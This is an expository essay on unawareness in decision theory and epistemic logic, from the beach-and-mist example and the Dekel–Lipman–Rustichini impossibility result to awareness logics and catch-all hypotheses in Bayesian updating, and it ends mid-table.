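# How a learning agent can allow for events it cannot imagine

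## What unawareness is, and why a complete list of events leaves it out

In decision theory and the theory of knowledge, unawareness means having no conception of an event. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person can conceive of an event but does not know whether it will happen. A roulette player is merely uncertain, because she can name every pocket where the ball may land. Columbus, as the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) observe in *Reverse Bayesianism*, could allow for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but was unaware of the possibility of finding a new continent. Computer scientists and economists have formally modelled unawareness since the late 1980s, and philosophers have more recently taken up the general problem. Probability theory, the standard mathematics of uncertainty, requires a complete list of possible outcomes. Someone who is unaware of a relevant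 event has an incomplete list and, in the simplest case, does not suspect that anything is missing.

### A day at the beach

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a woman deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home and finish a television series. Home will be pleasant whatever the weather, but how pleasant the beach will be depends on the weather. She thinks it could be sunny or cloudy, and the possibility of mist has not occurred to her.

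Her list of the ways the world might be, {sunny, clouded}, is her state space, which statisticians call the sample space. An event is any set of states, so "sunny" is an event and so is "sunny or clouded", which contains every state on her list. A partition is a set of events of which exactly one must happen. Given her list, "sunny" and "clouded" form a partition. A probability function P gives each event a number between 0 and 1. The whole state space gets 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose she thinks sun and cloud are equally likely, so that P(sunny) = P(clouded) = 0.5.

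Suppose that a sunny beach is worth 10 to her, a cloudy beach 2, and home 5. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies its value in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. The beach comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which beats 5, so she goes to the beach. Had she thought of mist, given it a probability of 0.2 and the other two states 0.4 each, and valued a misty beach at 0, the beach would have come to 4.8 and she would have stayed at home. Her first calculation goes wrong because it leaves out a state, even though the arithmetic is correct.

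Bradley (2015) says explicitly in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that states must exclude one another and exhaust all the possibilities. He considers the standard (Bayesian) theory essentially correct for agents who are aware of every relevant option and possibility and can judge each precisely, but holds that it does not apply to agents who fall short of this.

### Where probability needs the complete list

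The requirement comes from the rule that the whole state space has probability 1. "Sunny" and "clouded" together make up her state space, so their probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves no probability for an event that isn't on the list.

She could give sun and cloud 0.4 each and keep 0.2 in reserve. The usual argument against this treats a probability as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. At her prices she would sell a bet on sun and a bet on cloud for 0.8 in total, and if the weather must be one or the other, she would have to pay out 1 and be certain to lose 0.2. Theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take accepting one as a mark of inconsistency. But on a misty day she would pay out nothing and keep her 0.8. If she instead follows the rule that the probabilities on her list must sum to 1, and prices each bet at 0.5, she will think it safe to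 buy the pair for 1, expecting her money back in any weather, and on a misty day she will lose all of it. The argument therefore supports the rule only if the list is complete.

The same limit applies to learning. The standard rule for learning is conditioning. When the agent finds out that an event B has happened, she changes her probability for any event A to P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. Suppose the woman has also been thinking about the wind, which does not bother her in itself but helps her judge the weather. She then learns that it is blowing from the sea, an event she had given a probability of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

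| State | Before | After learning of a sea wind |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, sea wind | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Sunny, land wind | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clouded, sea wind | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Clouded, land wind | 0.2 | 0 |

The probabilities of the land-wind states drop to zero, and she divides the other two by 0.4, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 3 and makes the column sum to 1 again. Conditioning can only move probability among the listed states. Since "sunny or clouded" covers her whole state space, P(sunny or clouded | B) = P(B) / P(B) = 1 for every B she could learn, so no weather report can lower it.

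Karni and Vierø describe the result as a universe that only shrinks, because new information can rule out states but cannot add any or raise an event's probability from zero. Grant and Quiggin remark in *Learning and Discovery* (2006) that economists therefore have a powerful theory of learning but no corresponding theory of discovery. Making the probabilities less exact does not by itself fill this gap. Svetlova and van Elst point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014) that many theories replace the single probability function with a set of them but still assume an exhaustive list of states. These theories represent ignorance about how likely the listed events are, but they leave out surprises, which come from events missing from the list.

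### Why mist does not have probability zero

Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero, because an agent conceives of a null event, one with probability zero. Many economic models keep the standard theory by treating events the agent is unaware of, such as mist in the woman's case, as null. This has some appeal because mist has no influence on her choice either way. Karni and Vierø illustrate the difference with an example from physics. A follower of Newton could describe light from a fast-moving flashlight travelling at the usual speed of light and no faster, but he believed that this could not happen. When physicists found that it does, they had to revise their judgment about something they already understood.

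Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero, as betting shows. Someone who gives mist probability zero gives "no mist" probability one, and would bet a thousand to win one that there will be no mist. Someone who has never thought of mist cannot bet on it either way. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, traces this to a symmetry: a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation. No probability function can reproduce this symmetry, because P(mist) and P(no mist) must sum to 1 and so cannot both be zero. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that, for the same reason, the existing methods for updating on events of probability zero do not carry over to unawareness. One such method keeps further probability functions in reserve for when an event that the main one excludes happens. This requires the agent to have already assessed the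 event, which an unaware agent has not done.

Li acknowledges that an observer could see little of this. Offering the woman a bet on mist would tell her about mist, and the bets she already understands may not show whether she is unaware of mist or has ruled it out. In Li's example, an urn holds red, black and white balls, and Alex is unaware of the red ones. He cannot bet on "not red", but he will readily bet on "black or white", which is the same event, just as he would if he had considered red and ruled it out. Similarly, the woman will stake a great deal on "sunny or clouded".

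In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) propose a better test, which counts an event as unforeseen if a statement that contains no information, such as "it might or might not happen", can change the agent's decision. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies the idea to someone who designs a contract without knowing what type of person will sign it. If she is certain that he is not of a given type, the question "Have you considered that he might be?" gives her no information and should not affect her. If she had never thought of the type, the same question may lead her to reassess everything. A friend who asks "What about mist?" could likewise make the woman go home without giving her any facts about the weather.

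Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, looks for a test that needs no such hint. A buyer of a firm can choose among three contracts that differ only in a clause about a possible lawsuit. Under the first, the buyer bears the cost of the suit, and under the second, the seller does. Under the third, the seller bears it, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no suit occurs. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero will not care who bears its cost, but will object to the extra payment because she is certain she would have to make it. If she instead gives "no lawsuit" probability zero, she will not mind the extra payment, but will care who bears the cost. Only a buyer who is unaware that a lawsuit is possible will be indifferent among all three. The test depends on her reading the contracts without taking in the clause, and Schipper concedes that we can learn much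 less from people's choices when the description of an option makes them aware.

A modeller can still reproduce an unaware person's choices by using zero probabilities. She puts the states the person has in mind and the states of the fuller description in one large space, and gives the fuller ones probability zero until the person discovers what was missing. But Li notes that the person's beliefs before and after the discovery are then unrelated, so the model places no restriction on how they change. Schipper objects that the probabilities in a similar construction belong to the modeller and are no longer anyone's beliefs.

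### Two ways in which a list can grow

When the woman comes to think of mist, her state space grows from {sunny, clouded} to {sunny, clouded, misty}. This is called expansion, which is awareness growth that adds a possibility incompatible with all those already listed. If she thinks of jellyfish instead, each of her old states splits into one with jellyfish and one without. This is called refinement. She can keep her old probabilities for sunny and clouded and divide each between its two new states, though she may have reasons to change them. In an expansion, she has to take some probability from the old states if mist is to have any, and conditioning doesn't determine where to take it from.

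Steele and Stefánsson make the distinction exact by describing each possibility with the simple statements that are true in it and calling the number of those statements its length. A pure expansion increases the number of possibilities without making any of them longer. A refinement also makes at least some of them longer, as when "sunny" becomes "sunny, jellyfish in the water". In their example, a tenant wondering whether to buy a flat has considered only whether her rent will go up. She expands her list when she realises that her landlord might sell, and refines it when she realises that interest rates might rise.

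Whether a new possibility counts as refinement or expansion can depend on what the agent had silently assumed. Li imagines Bob, who is unaware of earthquakes and considers a bet that pays him $10 if it rains and costs him $10 if it does not. If he means rain whatever else occurs, his two states cover everything but are coarse. If he is taking a world without earthquakes for granted, his states leave some situations out. Similarly, mist refines the woman's list of weather if she would have counted a misty morning as "clouded", and expands it if she pictured only a dry grey sky. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, holds that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the capacity to tell possibilities apart, which orthodox Bayesian theory can accommodate. Steele and Stefánsson disagree because they want to describe the agent's own view of her situation, and an agent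 who does not suspect she is missing anything has no event in mind for mist to refine.

### Why bounded agents have short lists

As Bradley says, real agents have limited skills, time and computing resources. These limits shorten their lists of events in several ways, most dramatically when an agent lacks a concept. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the plant's effect on the climate did not figure in the decision, though today it would be one of the best reasons to choose the plant over imported coal. Steele and Stefánsson, who give this example, note that scientists had discovered the possibility of a man-made greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it became widely known only in the 1970s.

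Lapses of attention are more common. Dekel and colleagues stress that an unforeseen event need not be inconceivable; the parties to a contract could often list such events if they took the time, but they don't. The woman's failure to think of mist is such a lapse.

An agent may also have all the relevant facts but not yet have done the reasoning that would put a possibility on the list. Grant and Quiggin describe an econometrician who explains countries' economic growth by initial income, capital stock and dominant religion. She notices that Hong Kong has grown faster than her model predicts and thinks of including openness to trade. She has drawn a new inference from the same data. She could not have avoided the gap by trying every model at the outset, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three variables from 50 candidates and more than ten billion ways to choose ten. A reasoner who could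 calculate without limit would have considered every combination from the start and could learn only from new data.

Steele and Stefánsson count all these cases as limited awareness. For them, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Schipper defines unawareness more narrowly, as a lack of conception. The difference hardly affects the decision itself, since a forgotten possibility gets no more weight than an inconceivable one, but it does affect the remedy. A checklist or ten more minutes' thought may remind the woman of mist, but neither would have led Columbus to conceive of America.

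### Predicting that, but not what

An agent may never notice that its list of events is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin imagine a physicist who fires electrons at a metal sheet and expects them either to pass through or to be absorbed. If gamma rays appear, he discovers a possibility he had never considered. Otherwise, the experiment ends as he expected and he remains unaware of that possibility. Up to this point, the woman has likewise been unaware of mist and unaware that anything is missing.

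In Steele and Stefánsson's own version of the example, she suspects that she has left out some kind of weather, so her table has a third column headed "??" as a placeholder for it. This is awareness of unawareness, the belief that there are, or may be, relevant events of which one has no conception. Li distinguishes it from unawareness of a particular event using the example of insurance companies in the 1970s, most of which were unaware that lead paint harms the body. They could have been aware that they were unaware of something, but not that they were unaware of the harm from lead paint, because they would have had to think of that harm to know this. The suspicion can also be mistaken, because a careful person may keep a "??" column when her list is already complete.

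Steele and Stefánsson centre their book on the puzzle this creates. An agent can never predict what she will become aware of, but people learn to recognise situations in which their awareness is likely to grow, so they can predict that it will. For example, part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of discovering kinds of film one did not know existed, and people manage to compare that prospect with an evening at home. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, likewise start from decision makers who anticipate learning things they cannot yet imagine.

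Steele and Stefánsson describe a "hard" position, on which it is incoherent to regard anyone as anticipating awareness growth. They defend a "soft" position, on which an agent can in some sense anticipate it and plan for it. The disagreement affects what the woman with the third column should do. If "??" stands for nothing she can reason about, she is left comparing 6 with 5 and should go to the beach. If it stands for something she can reason about, she needs a probability for it and a value for a day at the beach under it, and she has to find both without knowing that the event she has overlooked is mist.

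## Saying in logic that there is something one is unaware of

The woman with the "??" column cannot name what she may have missed, so it isn't obvious that she can state her suspicion without contradiction, let alone attach a number to it. This is a question for epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Its standard model cannot represent even plain unawareness, so economists and logicians had to change the model before they could add the suspicion that something is missing.

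### Knowledge in a state space

The standard model begins with a state space, Ω. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it happens in all of them. The states in which she knows an event E form an event, K(E), so she can also know, or fail to know, that she knows E. With ¬ for "not", ¬K(E) is the event that she does not know E, and K¬K(E) is the event that she knows that she does not know it.

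Economists usually assume that the states fall into separate groups, and that the agent always knows which group the true state is in but not which state within it. Then whenever she does not know that an event has occurred, she knows that she does not know. This does not fit people who have failed to foresee something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) borrow an example from the economist Hart in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. Hart planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations would rule out his driveway. He did not know that they would, but it would be absurd to say he knew that he did not know this.

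In 1994 Modica and Rustichini used this gap to define unawareness in terms of knowledge. An agent is unaware of E if she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

The sign ∩ denotes the states that belong to both events. Dekel and colleagues use a three-state story about Watson, Sherlock Holmes's assistant, to show what can go wrong. In state a, a man has broken into the house and the dog barks. In state b, a dog has broken in and the cat howls. In state c, nobody has broken in and the house is quiet. Watson draws the right conclusion from either noise, so in a he considers only a possible, and in b only b. In c he considers all three states possible, because it does not occur to him that an intruder would have made one of the animals bark or howl.

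| Event E | K(E) | ¬K(E) | K¬K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man has broken in: {a} | {a} | {b, c} | {b} | {c} |
| Watson is unaware of that event: {c} | none | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | none |

The top row shows, as intended, that Watson is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder when the house is quiet. The bottom row applies the definition again, to the event that he is unaware of this possibility, and there is no state in which he is unaware of that event. So in state c he is unaware of a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of one. Dekel and colleagues consider this unreasonable.

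The definition also counts too many people as unaware. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, imagines an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when the firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he thinks he has it. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it.

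### The theorem of 1998

A better definition of unawareness would not have fixed the model. Dekel and colleagues left unawareness undefined and let U be any operation on events that meets three conditions. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty event, which happens in no state.

- Plausibility, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E): an agent who is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. This keeps one direction of Modica and Rustichini's definition.
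- KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅: she never knows of a particular event that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)): if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They then added a standard assumption about knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, on which the agent always knows the trivial event that contains every state. Together these imply that U(E) is empty for every E, so that nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

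U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose that in some state the woman is unaware of mist. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of mist. By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of mist. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of mist. "She does not know that she is unaware of mist" is therefore true in every state, so it is the event Ω. This means that she does not know Ω in the supposed state, which is a contradiction because by necessitation she knows Ω in every state. So there is no state in which she is unaware of mist.

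Necessitation implies that an agent knows truths about things she has never thought of, so it is an obvious assumption to drop. But dropping it achieves little if the model keeps monotonicity, the assumption that an agent who knows an event also knows every event that contains it. Ω contains every event, so an agent who knows anything also knows Ω. An unaware agent does not know Ω, so she knows nothing.

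The same link limits a recent result. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, drops necessitation but keeps monotonicity and the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true. Rathke reads ¬K(Ω) as "the agent does not know everything", proves that K¬K(Ω) is empty, and concludes that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything. But under monotonicity, ¬K(Ω) holds only where the agent knows no event at all, and it is unsurprising that such an agent does not know that she knows nothing. The proof also does not rule out that an agent who knows Ω knows that she does.

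If the model gives up both necessitation and monotonicity, an agent can be unaware of some events and still know others, as Dekel and colleagues show with a three-state example. But in one state of that example, she is aware of Ω without knowing it. They find this unacceptable, because someone who is aware of sunshine surely knows that if it is sunny, it is sunny. Suppose, then, that an agent who is aware of at least one event must know Ω. As before, an agent who is unaware of one event does not know Ω, so she must be unaware of every event.

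Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of the standard model. First, each state is a complete description of a way the world might be, in which every statement is either true or false. Second, the model identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true, so an agent who knows one statement also knows any other that is true in the same states, and the same holds for awareness. The states therefore have to serve as both the modeller's and the agent's description of the world, but an agent who has overlooked something has a poorer description than the modeller. None of this rules out awareness of unawareness. KU introspection excludes knowing that one is unaware of a specific thing, such as mist, but an agent can still know that there is something it is unaware of.

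### Ways round the theorem

Fagin and Halpern had already stopped identifying statements with sets of states in 1988. Halpern and Rêgo explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that the 1988 logic keeps the ordinary states and adds an awareness operator, which gives each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state she considers possible, and explicitly if it is also on her list. "It is sunny" and "it is sunny, and it is either misty or not misty" are true in exactly the same states, but the woman's list may include only the shorter sentence. She can therefore fail to know explicitly that it is either misty or not, even though this is true in every state.

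The modeller can put any sentences on the list. They can be the sentences whose basic terms the agent understands or, for an agent with limited computing power, those whose truth she can compute within a given time. Because the modeller writes the list by hand, the logic does little to explain why an agent is aware of one thing and not another. Most applications restrict the list by assuming that the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it, and that she knows what she is aware of.

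Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006) instead dropped the assumption that every statement is true or false in every state. Their model has many state spaces, ordered from poorer to richer in detail, and projections that map each richer state to the poorer one left when some of the detail is removed. For example, a poor space might have the states "sunny" and "clouded", and a richer one might split each of them according to whether there are jellyfish in the water. If the woman has never thought of jellyfish, the states she considers possible all lie in the poor space, even when the true state is one of the four in the richer space. "There are jellyfish" is neither true nor false in the poor space. So she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it, which makes her unaware of it by Modica and Rustichini's definition.

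The proof of the theorem no longer works, because "She does not know that she is unaware of jellyfish" is true throughout the rich space but has no truth value in the poor one. It is therefore not the trivial event, and she can fail to know it while knowing everything that is trivially true in her own terms. Holliday counts this as a failure of KU introspection in its original form, because the model has a separate empty event for each space instead of a single one.

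Economists apply this model more than any other, but the ordinary algebra of events does not hold in it. Normally "E, and either E or F" is the same event as E. In this model the two can differ, because F may bring in vocabulary that E lacks. Holliday's objection about the overconfident investor still applies, since the model keeps Modica and Rustichini's definition. Projections also suit refinement better than expansion. A misty day needs a counterpart in the poor space, and there may be no suitable one if the woman has listed only sunny and cloudy days.

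Holliday's own model keeps the ordinary algebra. It has a single space, but some of its possibilities are partial, meaning they leave questions open and have refinements that settle them. His version of the Watson story has three possibilities: m leaves open whether the dog barks, b settles that it does, and n settles that it does not. The event "the dog barks" contains only b, and its negation contains only n. An agent is aware of an event only if, for every possibility she is aware of, she is also aware of any coarsest refinements it has in the event or in the event's negation. In b, Watson is aware of all three possibilities. In n, he is aware only of m, so he cannot draw the distinction between barking and not barking.

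His unawareness of the barking is the event {n}. Since he cannot tell b from n, he is unaware of this event too, as AU introspection requires. He never knows it either, because it does not hold in m or b, and in n he is unaware of it. KU introspection therefore holds, and so does necessitation. Plausibility fails because "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is the trivial event, which Watson knows.

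Holliday argues that this is right. Watson knows the event under a description such as "it is raining or it is not", and an event does not specify which other sentences express it. Similarly, a student may be aware of one number without being aware of every number from which it could be calculated. Holliday therefore requires the second half of plausibility only when ¬K(E) is not the trivial event, and shows that unawareness is then possible.

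Because the model no longer defines awareness through knowledge, it can also describe the overconfident investor. He is aware of the firm's profitability, falsely believes that he knows of it, and is unaware of the fraud that would have made him hesitate. But the modeller has to specify awareness separately. Holliday gives two models in which an agent knows and believes exactly the same events, though he is fully aware in only one of them. A model of awareness of events also cannot distinguish a trivial truth that the woman at the beach understands from one that mentions mist, unless the modeller adds a language and specifies which sentences she is aware of.

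### Knowing that there is something, without naming it

Suppose the woman tries to express her suspicion in Fagin and Halpern's logic, where Up means "she is unaware of p", Ap means "she is aware of p", and K stands for explicit knowledge. Every statement of unawareness in this language has to name what she is unaware of, as "U(misty)" does. She cannot know that sentence, just as the insurers could not know that they were unaware of the harm from lead paint. She also cannot know a list such as "I am unaware of mist, or of jellyfish, or of an oil spill", because she would have to be aware of every item on it.

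Halpern and Rêgo solved this by letting the language quantify over propositions. The woman's belief becomes K∃pUp, "she knows that there is some p of which she is unaware". No basic proposition appears in it, so she can be aware of the whole sentence without being aware of mist. The order of the symbols matters, because ∃pKUp would mean that there is some particular proposition of which she knows she is unaware, which KU introspection rules out. Similarly, a shopkeeper who finds the till short may know that someone has stolen from it without knowing who.

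People often rely on such knowledge. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of treatments the doctor has never heard of. Halpern and Rêgo give an example with a single state, in which an investor and a broker are both aware that the stock market is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, but only the broker is aware that Amazon is about to announce a large increase in earnings. The investor's list contains the sentence about the market and the sentence "there is something of which the broker is aware and I am not". Both sentences are true, so he explicitly knows both, and he has a reason to give the broker his money although he cannot say what the broker will do with it.

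The quantifier ranges over sentences, because in this logic sentences are what an agent is aware or unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo restrict it to sentences that contain no quantifiers themselves. Otherwise, to find out whether "every sentence is true" is true, one would first have to know whether that same sentence is true. Because of the extra expressive power, no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid, although a program can list all the valid formulas one after another.

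A subtler problem comes from the usual assumption that an agent is aware of a sentence if she is aware of all its basic propositions. "There is something of which I am unaware" contains no basic propositions, so every agent would be aware of it, even one who has never had the thought. Halpern and Rêgo consider this unreasonable in many applications and offer a weaker assumption that avoids it.

### Being unsure whether anything is missing

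The woman may be unsure whether her list is complete. The logic with quantifiers could represent an agent who knows that she is unaware of something, or one who knows that she is aware of everything, but not one who is unsure. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, traced the problem to two assumptions. One is that the agent knows what she is aware of, so her list of sentences is the same in every world she considers possible. The other is that the language is the same in every world. Her list therefore covers the whole language either in all the worlds she considers possible or in none of them, so she knows whether it is complete.

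They repair this by letting each world have its own language. Suppose the woman is aware of only one basic proposition, "sunny", and considers two worlds, s and t, possible.

| World | Basic propositions in its language | Those she is aware of | "She is aware of everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | sunny | sunny | true |
| t | sunny, q | sunny | false |

Her awareness is the same in both worlds, but it covers the whole language of s and only part of the language of t. She therefore does not know whether she is aware of everything, since this is true in s and false in t. The letter q is only a label for whatever she may have missed. Replacing it with another unused letter throughout the model would not change what she knows, though a world with two such labels differs from a world with one.

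Some familiar laws fail as a result. In world s, the woman knows of each sentence in the language that she is aware of it. The Barcan formula, a standard principle of quantified logic, would then imply that she knows she is aware of every sentence. She does not know this, because she does not know that s is the actual world. In t, she is unaware of something without knowing that she is. These failures seem acceptable, since the logic was meant to capture this kind of doubt. Board and Chung independently found the same problem and the same solution, though in their version agents are unaware of objects rather than sentences.

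The repair also connects the separate lines of work. A sentence containing q has no truth value in s, much as "there are jellyfish" has none in the poor space of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Halpern and Rêgo show that, under standard assumptions, the part of their logic without quantifiers obeys exactly the same axioms as that model, and that awareness again fits Modica and Rustichini's definition. Their logic can therefore represent what that model does and also express an agent's knowledge that it is unaware of something. They remark that it is not clear how to express this knowledge directly with the ordered state spaces.

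### Placeholders for what one does not understand

So far the woman can say only that something may be missing. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, added probabilities to the logic and asked what happens when she finds out what is missing. They distinguish real propositions, such as "misty", from shadow propositions, which stand for her vague conception of whatever she has missed. The states she considers possible contain the real propositions she is aware of and perhaps some shadow propositions. If the actual state contains a real proposition she is unaware of, she does not consider that state possible. At best, she considers one in which a shadow proposition takes the real one's place.

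When she becomes aware of mist, she replaces a shadow with it. She drops any state that contains no shadow, because it has no place for the new proposition, and conditions on the remaining states. Making a discovery can therefore, by itself, change her beliefs about other things. Halpern and Piermont give the example of an observer who sees someone behave oddly, and becomes less sure that the person is irrational after finding that he himself had not fully understood the situation.

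A version of the beach example shows how the rule works. The woman sees the local bathers packing up under a clear sky. She gives probability 0.8 to having thought of everything, in which case she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the bathers have a good reason to leave. She gives 0.2 to having missed one thing, in which case the chance is 0.75. Overall, the probability that they have a good reason is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. A friend then mentions the possibility of mist, but tells her nothing about the bathers or today's weather. The woman rules out the states in which she had thought of everything, and conditioning on the remaining states raises the probability to 0.75.

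The rule constrains her new beliefs only if she had not been certain that she was aware of everything. It also doesn't determine how she should interpret a discovery. If a state contains two shadows, one true and one false, she has to judge how likely mist is to be the true one. Halpern and Piermont allow her to divide the state's probability between the two readings in any proportion. The earlier model fixes the total probability of each old state, but how likely she thinks mist is may depend on a choice she could not have made in advance.

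How people interpret a discovery can matter to others. In a standard economic argument, restaurants with the top hygiene grade display it, so those with the next grade display theirs to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on down the scale. But diners who have never heard of the grades can't infer anything from a missing one. Halpern and Piermont show that a restaurant with a B, an above-average grade, may prefer to hide it if it expects diners to take any posted grade for the result of a pass-fail test.

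Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, start from two languages rather than assuming a common space or language. The languages may belong to two people, or to one person before and after her awareness grows. They ask how well a statement in one translates into the other. In their example, one trader describes the price of oil in steps of 10 dollars and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first trader cannot say exactly. The first trader's closest statements are "between 80 and 100 dollars", which implies the original, and "between 70 and 110 dollars", which the original implies. They prove that translations meeting their conditions exist exactly when both languages can describe events in one joint state space.

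Now suppose that only the trader who thinks in yuan is aware that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic. "Below 200 yuan" then includes negative prices, which no statement in the other trader's language covers. Guerdjikova and colleagues translate "below 200 yuan" upwards as \*, an event that includes everything the other trader can describe and possibly more. He cannot divide \* more finely than his language allows, and \* may have no negation. The woman's "??" is meant to be narrower, since it excludes the states already on her list and stands only for weather that is neither sunny nor clouded.

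## Adding one placeholder event for everything unforeseen

The woman needs a probability for "??" before she can use it in her decision. The simplest method is to treat it as one more event on her list. Philosophers call such an event a catch-all, because it stands for whatever the list leaves out. The economist G. L. S. Shackle's "residual hypothesis" is a similar idea. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, she gives 0.4 to sunny, 0.4 to clouded and 0.2 to "??", so her probabilities sum to 1 again.

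This answers the betting argument against holding 0.2 in reserve, because 0.2 is now her price for a third bet, which pays 1 if the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy. If she sells this bet along with those on sun and cloud, she takes in 1 and pays out 1 in any weather. She can settle the third bet even if she had never thought of mist, because anyone standing in mist can see that it is neither sunny nor cloudy.

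The catch-all also lets evidence lower her confidence that her list is complete. Suppose she again learns that the wind is blowing from the sea. She earlier gave a sea wind a probability of 0.2 on a sunny day and 0.6 on a cloudy one. Suppose she gives it 0.9 in weather she has not thought of.

| Event | Before | Probability of a sea wind, given the event | Product | After learning of a sea wind |
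|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Clouded | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| ?? | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products sum to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. Her probability for "sunny or clouded" falls from 0.8 to 0.64, whereas on her old list it could not change from 1.

Suppose that, before she hears about the wind, a friend mentions mist to her. The catch-all splits into "misty" and a new, smaller "??", which stands for weather that is not sunny, clouded or misty. She might give them probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. Since these come from the 0.2 she had already set aside, she can leave sun and cloud at 0.4 each, though the arithmetic doesn't require this.

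### Theories nobody has proposed yet

Philosophers of science introduced the catch-all to address the problem of new theories, which is the woman's difficulty on a larger scale. On the Bayesian account, a scientist spreads probability over rival theories and conditions on the results of experiments. If the listed theories share all the probability, a theory proposed later starts with a probability of zero, and no experiment can raise it.

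*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) finds the idea of a catch-all hypothesis in remarks that the statistician Savage made in a discussion published in 1962. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony made it part of an account of scientific reasoning. In his account, scientists weigh a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and add new ones as they come up, and the catch-all covers every hypothesis outside that set. Shimony advised against assigning the catch-all a numerical probability.

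In John Earman's 1992 account, scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability for a new theory and leave the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) recounts two of Earman's objections to this method. The first is that later theories get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth about 0.0002, only because someone thought of it later. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes what scientists count as possible. Physicists in 1900 could have reserved some probability for "some other theory of gravity", but it is less clear that this placeholder would have included curved space, a notion they did not have.

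Other philosophers replaced the single catch-all with several more specific placeholders. Maher (1995) used a variable for each future theory, and Henderson and colleagues (2010) used a fixed hierarchy of abstract hypotheses that new theories fill in. Steele and Stefánsson object that these models allow only discoveries for which the modeller has already included a placeholder.

### What does an unknown hypothesis predict?

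The woman had no basis for her figure of 0.9 for a sea wind. She didn't know what weather "??" might turn out to be, so she couldn't judge how often it comes with a sea wind. This is the most common objection to catch-alls, and it affects more than the catch-all itself.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The likelihood of a hypothesis H is P(E | H), the probability of the evidence E if H is true. To find P(E), the agent multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) and adds up the results. That sum includes the catch-all. Without the catch-all's likelihood, she cannot calculate P(E), which she needs to calculate the new probability of any hypothesis on her list.

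Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the precautions required by law and a 20% chance if it does not. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The likelihood of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If these are the only possibilities and she initially thought them equally likely, she is now practically certain that the kitchen is careless.

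Suppose instead she had given each of them a probability of 0.4 and kept 0.2 for "something else". The result would then depend on how probable five positives are if something else is going on.

| Assumed likelihood of the catch-all | Careless kitchen, after the tests | Something else, after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.00032 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.940 |
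| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |

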